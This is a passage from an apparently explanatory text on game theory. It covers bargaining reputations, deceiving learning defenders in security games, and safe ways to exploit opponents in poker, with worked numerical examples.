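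When both sides can build a reputation, neither may give way for a long time. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul analysed this case in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Suppose two people are dividing a sum of 1 and each demands 0.6. Delay reduces the value of any agreement by 1% a day. For each person, there is a 1% chance that they will never accept less than 0.6.

A rational bargainer can take 0.4 now or wait for the other to give in. Waiting a day costs 0.004, and the bargainer gets an extra 0.2 if the other gives in. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other has at least a 2% chance of giving in each day. In equilibrium, each rational bargainer gives in at that rate. Neither can expect more than the 0.4 available on the first day, so the delay wastes about a fifth of the sum.

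After 100 days without an agreement, each bargainer still thinks the other is only about 7% likely to be truly stubborn. Holding out for one more day is weak evidence, because a pretender would probably have done so too. Abreu and Gul also found that bargainers waste less when they can choose from many stubborn positions to imitate and truly stubborn people are very rare. The bargainers then agree almost at once, and the more patient one gets a larger share.

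### After a move no rational player should make

Sometimes an agent does something the observer thought was impossible. The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. In one version, Alice has a pile of 4 coins and a pile of 1. She can take the larger pile and give Bob the smaller, which ends the game, or push both piles to Bob, which doubles them. Bob then has the same choice. Each player has two turns, and if Bob pushes on his last turn, Alice gets the larger pile.

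On the last turn, Bob would take 32 coins, because pushing would leave him with 16. Alice should therefore take 16 on her second turn, since pushing would leave her with 8. By the same reasoning, Bob should take 8 on his first turn and Alice should take 4 at the start.

Now suppose that Alice pushes. If Bob had been certain that she would take the coins, Bayes' rule cannot tell him what to believe, because it would require dividing by zero. He has at least three explanations to consider:

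- Alice made a slip. She will probably take the coins next time, so Bob should take 8 now.
- Alice doesn't reason backwards from the end, or she wants Bob to do well. She will probably push again, so Bob should push and collect 32 later.
- Alice is pretending. She wants Bob to push so that she can take 16, so he should take 8 now.

Bob should push if he thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that Alice will push again. Suppose he initially believes that 5% of people always push and that everyone else pushes only by mistake, 2% of the time. After Alice pushes once, the probability that she always pushes is 72%, so Bob should push too.

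But a rational Alice who knew this would push on purpose. If all rational players did so, Bob would learn nothing from her push, the probability would stay at 5%, and he should take the coins. If rational players make no slips, then in equilibrium a rational Alice pushes 32% of the time, and Bob responds by pushing one time in seven. A push is then some evidence that Alice always pushes, but not enough for Bob to rely on it.

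In experiments, few people take the coins at the first opportunity. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, who ran an early experiment in 1992, could explain their results by assuming that about 5% of players were altruists and that others took advantage of the chance that their opponent was one.

It is unclear whether skilled players behave differently. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that every chess grandmaster in their experiment stopped at the first chance. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff replicated the experiment, none of their 16 grandmasters did. Grandmasters can surely reason a few moves ahead, so those who pushed probably did so because they expected the other player to push. In the version above, a one-in-seven chance that Bob will push is enough to make Alice's first push worthwhile. Her push is irrational only if she has good reason to think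 Bob will take the coins.

### Misleading a defender that learns

The same kind of pretence can mislead learning software. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. In the security version, a defender chooses how often to guard each target, and an attacker studies the patrols before choosing where to strike. Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard have used scheduling systems based on these games.

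If the defender doesn't know what the attacker values, it can try different patrols and learn from his responses. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show how he can exploit this. In their example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from A, 1 from B and nothing if the guard is at the target he attacks. He can pretend that A is worth only 1 to him.

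| | Guard at A | Guard at B | Attacker's average | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker behaves honestly | 75% | 25% | 0.75 | -0.25 |
| Attacker pretends A is worth 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | -0.50 |

To be convincing, the attacker has to respond to every patrol as if both targets were worth 1. If the defender tries guarding A 60% of the time, the attacker must choose B and earn 0.6 on average, although attacking A would earn him 1.2. Anyone who knew his real values would think he had made a mistake. Gan and colleagues leave such losses out of their calculation because they expect the learning to be short and the resulting patrol to last a long time.

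The attacker keeps up the act after the learning ends, so the defender cannot distinguish him from someone who really values both targets equally, however long it observes him. Because the defender also values them equally, it thinks the game is zero-sum.

Like Gan and colleagues, Nguyen and Xu (2019) prove in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* that if the attacker can imitate any values, his best lie makes the defender play its maximin strategy. The defender could have worked out that strategy without learning anything about him. In one of Nguyen and Xu's examples, the attacker and the defender each get a payoff of one third if the attacker is honest. If he tells his best lie, the defender stops guarding the target he wants, which raises his payoff to 1 and lowers the defender's to 0.

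Playing a maximin strategy also limits the damage from deception. The defender still gets at least its guaranteed payoff, so it loses only what it could have gained by learning.

Simulations suggest that the size of this loss depends on which lies the attacker can tell. In Gan and colleagues' random games, the defender lost very little on average by ignoring deception. The loss became large when they added an attacker type that any attacker could imitate and whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. Nguyen and Xu also found substantial losses, which grew when the attacker could lie about more targets or by larger amounts. Defenders usually have to take a directly opposed enemy seriously, so the results with large losses are probably more relevant to security.

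The maximin result does not carry over to mixed-motive games. In Nguyen and Xu's example, two people want to go out together, but the leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball. Each gets 2 for going together to their own favourite, 1 for going together to the other's favourite and 0 for going separately. If the follower is honest, the leader chooses opera and the follower gets 1. The follower's best lie is to act as if company didn't matter and basketball were always better. The leader then chooses basketball, and the follower gets 2. Pretending that their interests were directly opposed would earn the follower only 4/3.

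As in Schelling's argument, the follower gains by seeming not to care about a result that is bad for both. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies deception in Stackelberg games generally, including cases where the leader learns from the follower's choices or by observing the follower's payoffs.

### Pretending to make mistakes

An attacker can also fake how rational he is. *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games* (Nguyen, Sinha and He, 2020) considers rangers who know what poachers want but not how carefully the poachers choose their targets. The rangers usually can't tell which poacher left which traces, so they fit a single value of the rationality parameter β to all the attacks.

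Suppose one of two sites is worth 1 more to every poacher than the other, and ordinary poachers have β = 2. They choose the better site 88% of the time, so 100 attacks would include about 12 on the worse site. If a single rational poacher adds 50 attacks on the worse site, the value of β that best fits the record falls from 2 to 0.35. The rangers will think poachers choose almost at random and may guard the better site too lightly. The rational poacher can then attack the better site.

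*Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2019) warns of a similar tactic in computer networks, where attackers may give up immediate rewards and act incomprehensibly so that the defender learns the wrong lesson.

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, propose a defence in which software calculates, for each possible true β of the ordinary attackers, what a clever attacker would make the defender learn. This gives a range of true values that could have produced the recorded β. The defender then chooses the patrol with the best worst-case result over that range, while allowing for one fully rational attacker.

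In simulations, as the deceiver's share of attacks grew, a defender that ignored the deception did much worse, while the results of one using this method fell far more gradually. However, the defender has to know that share, and the method assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender. A deceiver who anticipated the correction could choose a different lie.

### Removing the reward for lying

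Gan and colleagues solve this by having the defender announce how it will respond to whatever it learns. Suppose it announces that it will guard A 50% of the time and B 49% if it learns that both targets are worth 1 to the attacker. An attacker who really valued them equally would attack B, so one who is pretending has to attack B too. He then earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

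The defender must choose a separate adjustment for each attacker type it might learn. If it also guarded B slightly less after learning the attacker's true values, an honest attacker would strike B and the defender would lose 0.76 on average, which is worse than being fooled. The defender must also consider small variations on each lie. An attacker who pretended that A was worth 1.1 instead of 1 would earn 1.43 if the defender had made no adjustment for that value.

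Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the defender's best set of responses in security games with a finite list of possible attackers. The best set is the one that, in the worst case, keeps the largest share of the payoff the defender would get against an honest attacker. With these responses, every attacker on the list does best by being honest. In other Stackelberg games the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

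They also suggest a simpler approach when the list is infinite or unknown. If an attacker is indifferent between several targets, the defender can steer it to any one of them by slightly reducing the guard there. The defender can choose that target at random, with a higher probability for targets where an attack would do the defender less harm. In the example, an attacker who pretends that A is worth 1 then gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.50, so lying still benefits it, but less. This defence uses the Boltzmann model, which researchers developed to describe imperfect human choices.

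### Tests that separate the cases

When an observer can't remove the reward for lying, it can look for a situation in which a pretender would behave differently from a truly irrational agent. Pretending brings a loss now and a gain later from how other people react, so a rational pretender stops when the loss exceeds the future gain.

A probe is an action by the observer that makes an agent lose a lot by pretending. The patrol that guards B only 49% of the time is a probe, because attacking B is a large loss for an attacker who wants A but no extra loss for one who values both targets equally.

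Probing fails to expose a pretender that gains more from its reputation than it loses by keeping up the pretence. A rational chain store loses 2 by fighting a price war instead of sharing the market, but gains 3 for each competitor it deters, so it will fight if that is certain to deter one more competitor. The competitor that tests the chain also loses money if a price war follows, while later competitors benefit from the information. Between partners, defecting once to see how the other reacts may start a series of retaliations, whether or not the other was pretending.

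Changing the stakes is another option, though better play at high stakes is poor evidence of pretence. A pool hustler misses easy shots when the bet is small and makes them when it is large, but an honest player may also improve when more money is at stake. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, for example, an agent picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if they differ in value by 1, 4.7% if they differ by 3 and only 0.2% if they differ by 6.

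Watching an agent play at several levels of stakes is more informative than watching at two. In the Boltzmann model, errors become gradually rarer as the stakes rise, while a hustler is likely to play badly up to some level and then improve suddenly. But the observer may have to lose a high-stakes game to find out. Designers of game-playing programs check whether their programs fall for this trick by using simulated opponents that play badly as bait and then punish any attempt to exploit them. A patient pretender may also avoid detection by continuing to lose until an even larger bet comes along.

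An observer can also watch the agent when it doesn't expect to be watched. A chain that fights only in towns where other competitors will hear about it is probably protecting a reputation. A bargainer who claims never to compromise may have compromised with strangers last year. Records from before the agent had any reason to impress the observer are especially useful, because the agent can't change them afterwards.

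Comparing how an agent acts in private and when observed fails if the agent suspects that someone may always be watching, or if it has no private occasions to compare. The agent may also act differently for reasons unrelated to pretence. A person may play more carefully in a tournament than among friends because the result matters more. An artificial agent may be easier to test, since its owner can run copies of it in many situations without telling them which ones are real. A company negotiating with another firm's software usually can't do that, so it has to decide how much to stake on an apparent weakness that may disappear as soon as the company tries to profit from it.

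## Playing safely and exploiting mistakes

A player who notices an apparent weakness in another player can guard against it, try to profit from it, or do some of both. Guarding is simpler because it requires some idea of how often the other player might act irrationally, but not in what way.

### Allowing for a chance of irrationality

In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, the opponent is rational with probability *p*, in which case it plays a best response. Otherwise it may do anything, so the player assumes it does whatever hurts the player most, even if this also hurts the opponent. The player chooses the best response to this mixture. The result is a Nash equilibrium if *p* is 1, and the player uses a maximin strategy if *p* is 0.

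In the game with Risky and Safe, the column player's only possible mistake is R, so R is also the worst case for the row player. The chance of irrationality is therefore the chance of R. The earlier threshold of 1 in 102 still applies, so Risky is better only if *p* is above 101/102, or about 99.02%. If the row player assumed that an irrational opponent tosses a coin between L and R, the threshold for *p* would fall to 100/102, or about 98.04%. In games with more actions, the worst case can differ more from a random choice.

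In Chicken, the safe equilibrium strategy is always to swerve if the chance of an irrational driver is above 10%. Below 10%, swerving nine times in ten is a safe equilibrium strategy, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but so is always going straight. A rational opponent swerves in the equilibrium where you go straight, so going straight earns 0.45 on average if the chance of an irrational opponent is 5%. Like Nash equilibrium, safe equilibrium doesn't determine which driver should give way.

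A safe equilibrium strategy can also differ from both the Nash equilibrium and maximin strategies. In another of Ganzfried's examples, a defender guards one of three targets. The Nash equilibrium strategy guards them 31%, 47% and 22% of the time, and it remains a safe equilibrium strategy until the chance of an irrational attacker reaches 31%. When that chance is between 31% and 57%, the defender should guard them 44%, 37% and 19% of the time. From 57%, the defender should use the maximin strategy, which guards them 61%, 1% and 37% of the time.

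Ganzfried proves that every game with finitely many players and actions has a safe equilibrium. For two players, he splits each into a rational half and a harmful half to produce an ordinary four-player game, which must have an equilibrium by Nash's theorem.

Ganzfried also proves that finding a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which has no known fast general method. The proof adds an action to the original game that leaves both players worse off than any original outcome would. The harmful halves always choose this action, which harms the other player equally whatever they do. It therefore doesn't affect the rational halves' choices, so they must be playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Small games are still manageable, and Ganzfried's exact method took about 4 seconds on average for two players with 25 actions each. It took nearly 8 minutes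 for three players with five actions each.

The player has to supply *p*, and estimating it can take hundreds of rounds, as in the Risky and Safe game. Safe equilibrium in its basic form also does not use the mistakes the opponent has made.

### Why a best response is dangerous

Exploiting an opponent means departing from equilibrium to profit from its mistakes. Most research concerns two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium play guarantees a fixed average payoff called the value of the game. If a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, the value is 0.

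A player can try to earn more by estimating the opponent's strategy and playing a best response to it. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the best response is always to play paper, which earns an average of 0.1 a round. But always playing paper loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors. Paper would still be the best response if the opponent played rock only 34% of the time and the other two equally, so a small estimated bias towards rock leads to the same extreme strategy as a large one.

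Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe several ways an estimate of an opponent's strategy can be wrong. The opponent may be improving, or may be faking a style they plan to change later. A poker player who seems cautious may just have had bad cards. It is also hard to tell which cards led to which bets, because opponents often don't show their cards.

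Small errors in estimating an opponent's strategy do limited harm. Ganzfried and Sun show that if no payoff is larger than *M* in size and the opponent has *N* actions, an error below δ in each action's probability changes a strategy's expected payoff by less than *MN*δ. In rock-paper-scissors, errors below one percentage point therefore change the expected payoff by less than 0.03 a round. The main danger is an opponent who stops playing as estimated.

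### Hedging against a wrong model

A restricted Nash response guards against this by assuming that the opponent follows the estimated model with some probability *w* and can otherwise play whatever strategy is worst for the player. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) explains how to calculate it. An enlarged game begins with a coin toss, seen only by the opponent, that decides whether the opponent must follow the model. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is the restricted Nash response.

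The free opponent knows that the player is trying to exploit the model and can take advantage of that. Assuming that this opponent plays the original game's equilibrium would be a mistake, because the hedge would then not protect the player against a counter-attack.

If the model is that the opponent always plays rock, the player chooses the strategy that maximises:

*w* × (average payoff against rock) + (1 - *w*) × (average payoff against the worst reply)

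Moving probability from scissors to paper gains 2 points against rock for each point of exploitability it adds, so it is worthwhile when 2*w* > 1 - *w*, or *w* > 1/3. Once no scissors are left, the player can only move probability from rock to paper, which gains half a point for each point of exploitability and is worthwhile only when *w* > 2/3.

| Weight on the model (*w*) | Restricted Nash response | Average against rock | Exploitability |
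|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Rock, paper and scissors equally | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. A simpler hedge is to toss a coin each round to decide between playing paper and using the uniform strategy. This also plays paper two thirds of the time, but it earns only 0.5 against rock and has an exploitability of 0.5. The restricted response is better on both measures because it never plays scissors, which loses to rock, and it plays rock more often, which beats an opponent who switches to scissors to counter paper.

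If the modelled opponent leans less towards rock, playing it 40% of the time, the two thresholds rise to 83% and 95%. Small mistakes are therefore worth exploiting only when the player is very confident in the model. Ganzfried and Sun report that weights of 0.95 or 0.99 are typical, and that such weights can keep most of the gain from a full best response while greatly reducing the risk. Ganzfried and Sun also consider the assumption of a perfect counter-attack too pessimistic. A player who is fairly confident in a model could instead prepare for opponents who differ slightly from it.

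The player can set a limit on losses directly. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling define an ε-safe strategy as one that loses at most ε relative to a safe value, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried notes that a restricted Nash response is, for some ε, the best reply to the model among the ε-safe strategies. Choosing the weight *w* therefore makes the same trade-off as choosing the limit ε.

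Using a single weight assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. After 1,000 hands of poker, a player may have seen an opponent's opening bet hundreds of times but its reply to a large raise only twice. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, by Johanson and Bowling, introduces data-biased responses, which give each of the opponent's decisions its own weight. The weight can be high for the opening bet and close to zero for the reply to a large raise, so the player exploits the opponent's opening habits but prepares for any reply to a large raise.

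Another approach is to keep a set of strategies that probably includes the opponent's true one. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses such a set to keep the expected payoff above the maximin level with high probability, and applies the method to a robot that learns to return a human player's table-tennis serves. This guarantee is weaker than ε-safety because it fails if the true strategy is outside the set.

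### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Even with a limit on the loss in each round, a player can keep falling further behind. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm once conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but they disproved this in 2015. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the method, in which the player risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away.

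An opponent gives a gift when its strategy is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. By using that equilibrium strategy, the player earns more than the value of the game. The player keeps an account that starts at zero and changes after each round by:

(the average payoff of the player's strategy against what the opponent did) - (the value of the game)

The player uses only strategies whose exploitability is no greater than the balance. The account records the strategy's average payoff, not the actual result, so a lucky win does not increase the balance.

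In plain rock-paper-scissors, the opponent can never give a gift. The only equilibrium strategy is to choose uniformly at random, which averages 0 against rock, paper and scissors alike. Even after the opponent plays rock 1,000 times in a row, the balance is still 0, so the player has to keep choosing uniformly to play safely.

Now suppose that the opponent can also forfeit a round, which counts as a loss. Forfeiting is a dominated action, meaning that another strategy (here, choosing uniformly among rock, paper and scissors) does better whatever the player does. If the opponent forfeits once, the balance rises to 1, and the player can safely play paper in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock, the balance rises to 2 and the player can continue. If the opponent plays scissors, the balance falls to 0 and the player returns to the uniform strategy. The player has then lost the gift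 but still has as much as equilibrium play would have guaranteed.

This rule gives good protection against pretence. An opponent who plays badly as bait has to give up some payoff first, and can expect to win back no more than that. Always playing rock loses nothing on average against someone who picks each move at random with equal probability, so an opponent could use it as bait without giving anything up. The rule therefore ignores it, and so misses the chance to exploit an opponent who really can't stop playing rock.

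Gifts are harder to measure in poker, because one hand shows only part of the opponent's strategy. In the version that Jeary and Turrini describe, the player sees the opponent's cards at the end of each hand. When counting gifts, the player assumes that the opponent would have played a best response in every situation that didn't arise, and so never overestimates a gift. In one variant of the method, the player follows an equilibrium strategy until the balance of gifts is large enough to cover the possible loss from a full best response.

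McCracken and Bowling's earlier method, Safe Policy Selection, also tracks the opponent's mistakes but adds a small allowance each round. With an allowance of 1/*t* in round *t*, the player can expect to lose at most 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, or 0.0075 a round. This allowance is enough to start exploiting an opponent who always plays rock. Jeary and Turrini object that the proof of safety applies only to endless games. Their objection matters most in short matches, since the allowance over 20 rounds is 3.6 points, or 0.18 a round.

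Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for the largest games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, so programs group similar hands and bet sizes together, solve the smaller game and translate the solution back to the full game. This gives only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini adapt the method by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy.

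The change makes the method usable but weakens its guarantee. A player who chooses rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each has a worst-case average of -0.01 points a round. Measured against that worst case, even an opponent who plays perfectly seems to give away 0.01 points a round. After 100 rounds, the player could therefore risk a whole point by playing paper, even though the opponent had made no mistakes. The player is still sure to average at least -0.01 points a round.

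### Checking the strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine several of these ideas in one method. The user sets a loss budget, and the software calculates the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. It works in four steps:

1. **Detection.** The software groups similar situations together and counts how often the opponent takes each action in them. It calculates a range for each true frequency, using a relative of the e-value tests described earlier. It flags an action only if the whole range is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
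2. **Model.** The software assumes the smallest departure that fits the range. If equilibrium play folds 20% of the time and the range for the opponent is 35% to 55%, the model adds 15 points to the opponent's folding rate. Where it has flagged nothing, it assumes equilibrium play.
3. **Restricted response.** The software calculates a hedged response to the model, with a weight between 0 and 0.9 on the model at each of the opponent's decisions.
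4. **Certificate.** The software works out the most that any opponent could win against the complete strategy. It uses the strategy only if the expected loss relative to equilibrium is within the budget. Otherwise it tries a lower weight.

The software repeats these steps at intervals, raising the weight by at most two levels each time. Because the fourth step doesn't use the model, a wrong model can reduce the gain but can't push the expected loss over the budget. Bad luck can still make the actual loss larger.

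The budget applies to each hand, so the guarantee differs from Ganzfried and Sandholm's. With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, a player could expect to lose up to 120 chips over 800 hands against a worst-case opponent. In return, the player can start exploiting before the opponent has given up any value through mistakes.

Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, two rounds of betting and an ante of one chip. It played ten runs of 800 hands against each of 24 simulated opponents. Twelve played the equilibrium except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve departed slightly from equilibrium in every situation.

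The comparison included an all-or-nothing rule, which tried a best response in 10% of hands and switched to it fully once the winnings from those trials were convincing. It also included an oracle, which knew each opponent's strategy in advance and always played the best response. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
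|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |
| Best response half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, weight fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |
| Oracle | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |

Li and Huang emphasise that their method gained about six times as much as the all-or-nothing rule. This comparison makes their method look better than it is, because the all-or-nothing rule did badly. It lost money overall against three opponents because it kept spending money on trials that never became convincing.

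The restricted response with a fixed weight compared better. It earned only 8% less and also stayed within the budget, but the method doesn't guarantee that. In a separate test with six of the opponents, a fixed weight of 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248, well over the limit. The certificate's main benefit is therefore that the user doesn't have to guess a safe weight.

Playing safely, the method still earned only about 18% of what the oracle earned, partly because of the budget and partly because it didn't know the opponent. In the test with six opponents, doubling the budget to 0.30 raised the gain from 0.160 to 0.234.

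### Bait and slow evidence

In a further test, one simulated opponent was a hustler that played badly until the software began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. The software lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand. A version with no budget lost 1.25 a hand, and its expected loss in a single hand reached 3.24.

An even harsher opponent played the best response from the start and recalculated it whenever the software changed strategy. The software's largest expected loss in any hand was 0.063, exactly the certificate's limit. In 36,000 hands of such tests, across Leduc and two other small games, Li and Huang found no violation larger than a small allowance for calculation error. A violation would have contradicted their proof, so these results mainly show that the program works as intended. Comparing the software with the unlimited version shows how much the budget matters.

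Getting enough evidence was a bigger problem than staying safe. To confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time rather than 10%, the software needs around 1,000 observations of the relevant kind of situation, but each kind comes up only 40 to 155 times in 800 hands. In a longer test with the twelve opponents who made small errors everywhere, the software had started exploiting one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

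Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they are rare. In a version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three, the software played three opponents who blundered in a situation that seldom came up. A best response would have earned at least 1.30 a hand against each of them, but the software gained nothing in 800 hands.

According to Li and Huang, people naturally make small errors across many situations, and this pattern takes the longest to confirm. Someone who plays a stranger for an evening would probably gain little from this method. It works better in long matches, or against opponents whose habits stay the same from one match to the next, such as a widely used program.

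A player could learn faster by trying unusual actions to see how the opponent responds, but these trials are also risky. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same worst-case limit to them. Every strategy the player uses, including those meant to gather information, must guarantee a payoff no more than a fixed amount below what the starting strategy guarantees.

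### What the guarantees depend on

The certificate is reliable only if the description of the game is complete and accurate. To calculate the worst case, the software needs a list of every action open to the opponent and the value of every result. Poker's rules provide this. A company negotiating a contract has no such list, and the other side may do something the company's model leaves out.

The payoffs must also be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game such as poker, the opponent's best response is the most harmful thing it can do, so a strategy that is safe against the best response is safe against every other opponent. In a mixed-motive game such as the one with Risky and Safe, an opponent's mistake can do far more damage than its best response.

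Finally, the game must be small enough to search completely. Leduc has 288 distinguishable situations in which a player may have to act, and the largest game that Li and Huang tried has 780. In Leduc, the certificate took 3 milliseconds to calculate and the restricted response took 6.6 seconds. But the certificate calculation follows every possible course of play, which is impossible in full-size poker.

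For larger games, researchers have combined restricted responses with programs that look only a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) proves a result that lets the user trade exploitation against safety, accounting for errors in those estimates. Milec and colleagues point out that this method assumes rational play beyond the point where the search stops, so it can't exploit later mistakes.

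The example is a version of Battleships played on a two-by-two board, where each player has one single-square ship. The opponent always fires at the top-left corner last, so a player who hides the ship there always wins. The older method scored 0.25, the same as equilibrium play, when it looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead. It scored the maximum of 1 only when it looked at least three ahead.

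Milec and colleagues' method also uses the model of the opponent beyond that point, and scored 1 at every depth. In Leduc it earned 2.3 a hand against an opponent who made mistakes in both betting rounds, compared with 1 for the older method. Against random opponents the difference was much smaller, 2.54 to 2.48. The new method relies on a short list of possible strategies for the rest of the game. In the Leduc test the list was too limited for the method to find an unexploitable strategy, even when the settings required one.

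### More than two players

With three players, a change of strategy that looks harmless can move payoffs between the other two. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the first player can switch to an action that takes 1 from the second player and gives 1 to the third, leaving the first player's own payoff at 0. But the second player can avoid the loss while the third still gains 1, so the first player ends up with -1.

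A check designed for two players would miss this, because it tests whether the second player can now earn more than before the switch. By dodging, that player only gets back to 0, so the check detects no problem. The warning sign is the third player's gain, even though the third player has no decision to make.

Li and Huang study this problem for poker programs that calculate a rough strategy in advance and refine it during play. Their measure of safety is the best-response gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. They prove that a refinement can increase the gap by no more than the sum of four amounts:

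- the payoff that the refining player could have gained in this part of the game but that the rough strategy failed to collect
- the error in calculating the refinement
- the total that the other players could gain over what the rough strategy led them to expect
- the possible change in the players' combined payoff, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a cut

The program can calculate this limit after each refinement and keep the rough strategy if the limit is too high. A standard refinement method raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes in 2% of cases in three-player Leduc poker and 29% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker, an even simpler game. The check rejected all of these refinements. It accepted 86% of all refinements in Leduc but only 41% in Kuhn, so it also rejected many that were harmless. In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took 27 seconds, while the refinement itself took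 nearly three hours.

This result doesn't extend safe exploitation to several players, because the program refines its own strategy without trying to profit from anyone's mistakes. The best-response gap also measures how much a player could gain by deviating, not how much the others could make that player lose. A small gap means the players are close to equilibrium together, but it doesn't guarantee any of them a particular payoff.

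Ganzfried suggests a way to use opponent models in games with several players. His safe equilibrium normally assumes that each irrational opponent does as much harm as possible. A player with models of the opponents can instead assume that each one follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response to everyone else. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the restricted Nash response. With more players or mixed motives, it still gives the player a reasoned strategy, but it doesn't limit the loss if an opponent follows neither the model nor its own interests.

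## Predicting and countering human error

With the methods in the previous section, a player learns about one opponent at a time and may need thousands of rounds to confirm a small mistake. A player who meets a stranger can instead use data about other people, because many people make similar mistakes. The player needs a model of those mistakes that works for new people and situations.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

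In the game "guess two thirds of the average", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 66.7, so a higher guess makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, then no guess above 44.4 makes sense either. Repeating this argument leads to 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

Level-k models assume that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. A level-0 player guesses at random, a level-1 player plays a best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33.3 and a level-2 player guesses 22.2.

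In the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The table uses an assumed Poisson distribution of levels with an average of 1.5, which makes high levels rare. A level-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Those players' guesses would average 40, so the level-2 player would guess two thirds of that, or 26.7.

| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
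|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random, averaging 50 | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In an experiment that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, so the best guess was about 24 or 25. A player who assumed that everyone else was rational would have guessed 0 and lost. A player who knows the equilibrium may still guess 22 because they expect the others to guess 33, so a low level doesn't prove that someone reasons poorly.

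### Noisy choices on both sides

Level-k players always carry out their plans perfectly. Quantal response models allow for slips by applying the Boltzmann model to games. A player chooses an action more often the better that action does on average against what the player expects the others to do. In a quantal response equilibrium, those expectations are also correct, so each player responds noisily to the others' actual noisy behaviour.

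In Chicken, for example, a driver who expects the other to go straight with probability *s* gains 1 - 10*s* by going straight instead of swerving. If both drivers have β = 1, the equilibrium value of *s* has to satisfy:

*s* = 1/(1 + e<sup>-(1 - 10*s*)</sup>)

The solution is about 0.22, compared with 0.1 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The drivers therefore crash about once in 20 meetings instead of once in 100.

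*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared these models on 93,460 decisions that 4,900 people made across 2,416 different two-player games with two actions per player. It scored each model on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and a neural network trained on the same kind of data scores 100%.

Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model of people who think one step ahead, choose noisily and dislike risk scored 82%. The score rose to 96% with two steps of thinking and a neural network that set the amount of noise for each game. Letting the number of steps vary as well added only one more percentage point.

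People therefore seem to make more mistakes in some games than in others, even when they think equally far ahead. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the games' complexity. Their measure of complexity correlated, though weakly, with how long people took to decide (0.21 in the main experiment and 0.23 in a second one).

The fitted parameters also suggest that people expect others to be much less careful than they are themselves. The parameter corresponding to β averaged 9.3 for people's own choices and 1.1 for the choices they expected from others. The players received no feedback between games, so these results may not apply to experienced players.

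### Planning patrols for fallible attackers

The best-studied use of such models is in security games. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) uses quantal response without level-k reasoning, because the attacker in these games sees the patrol probabilities and doesn't have to guess what the defender will do.

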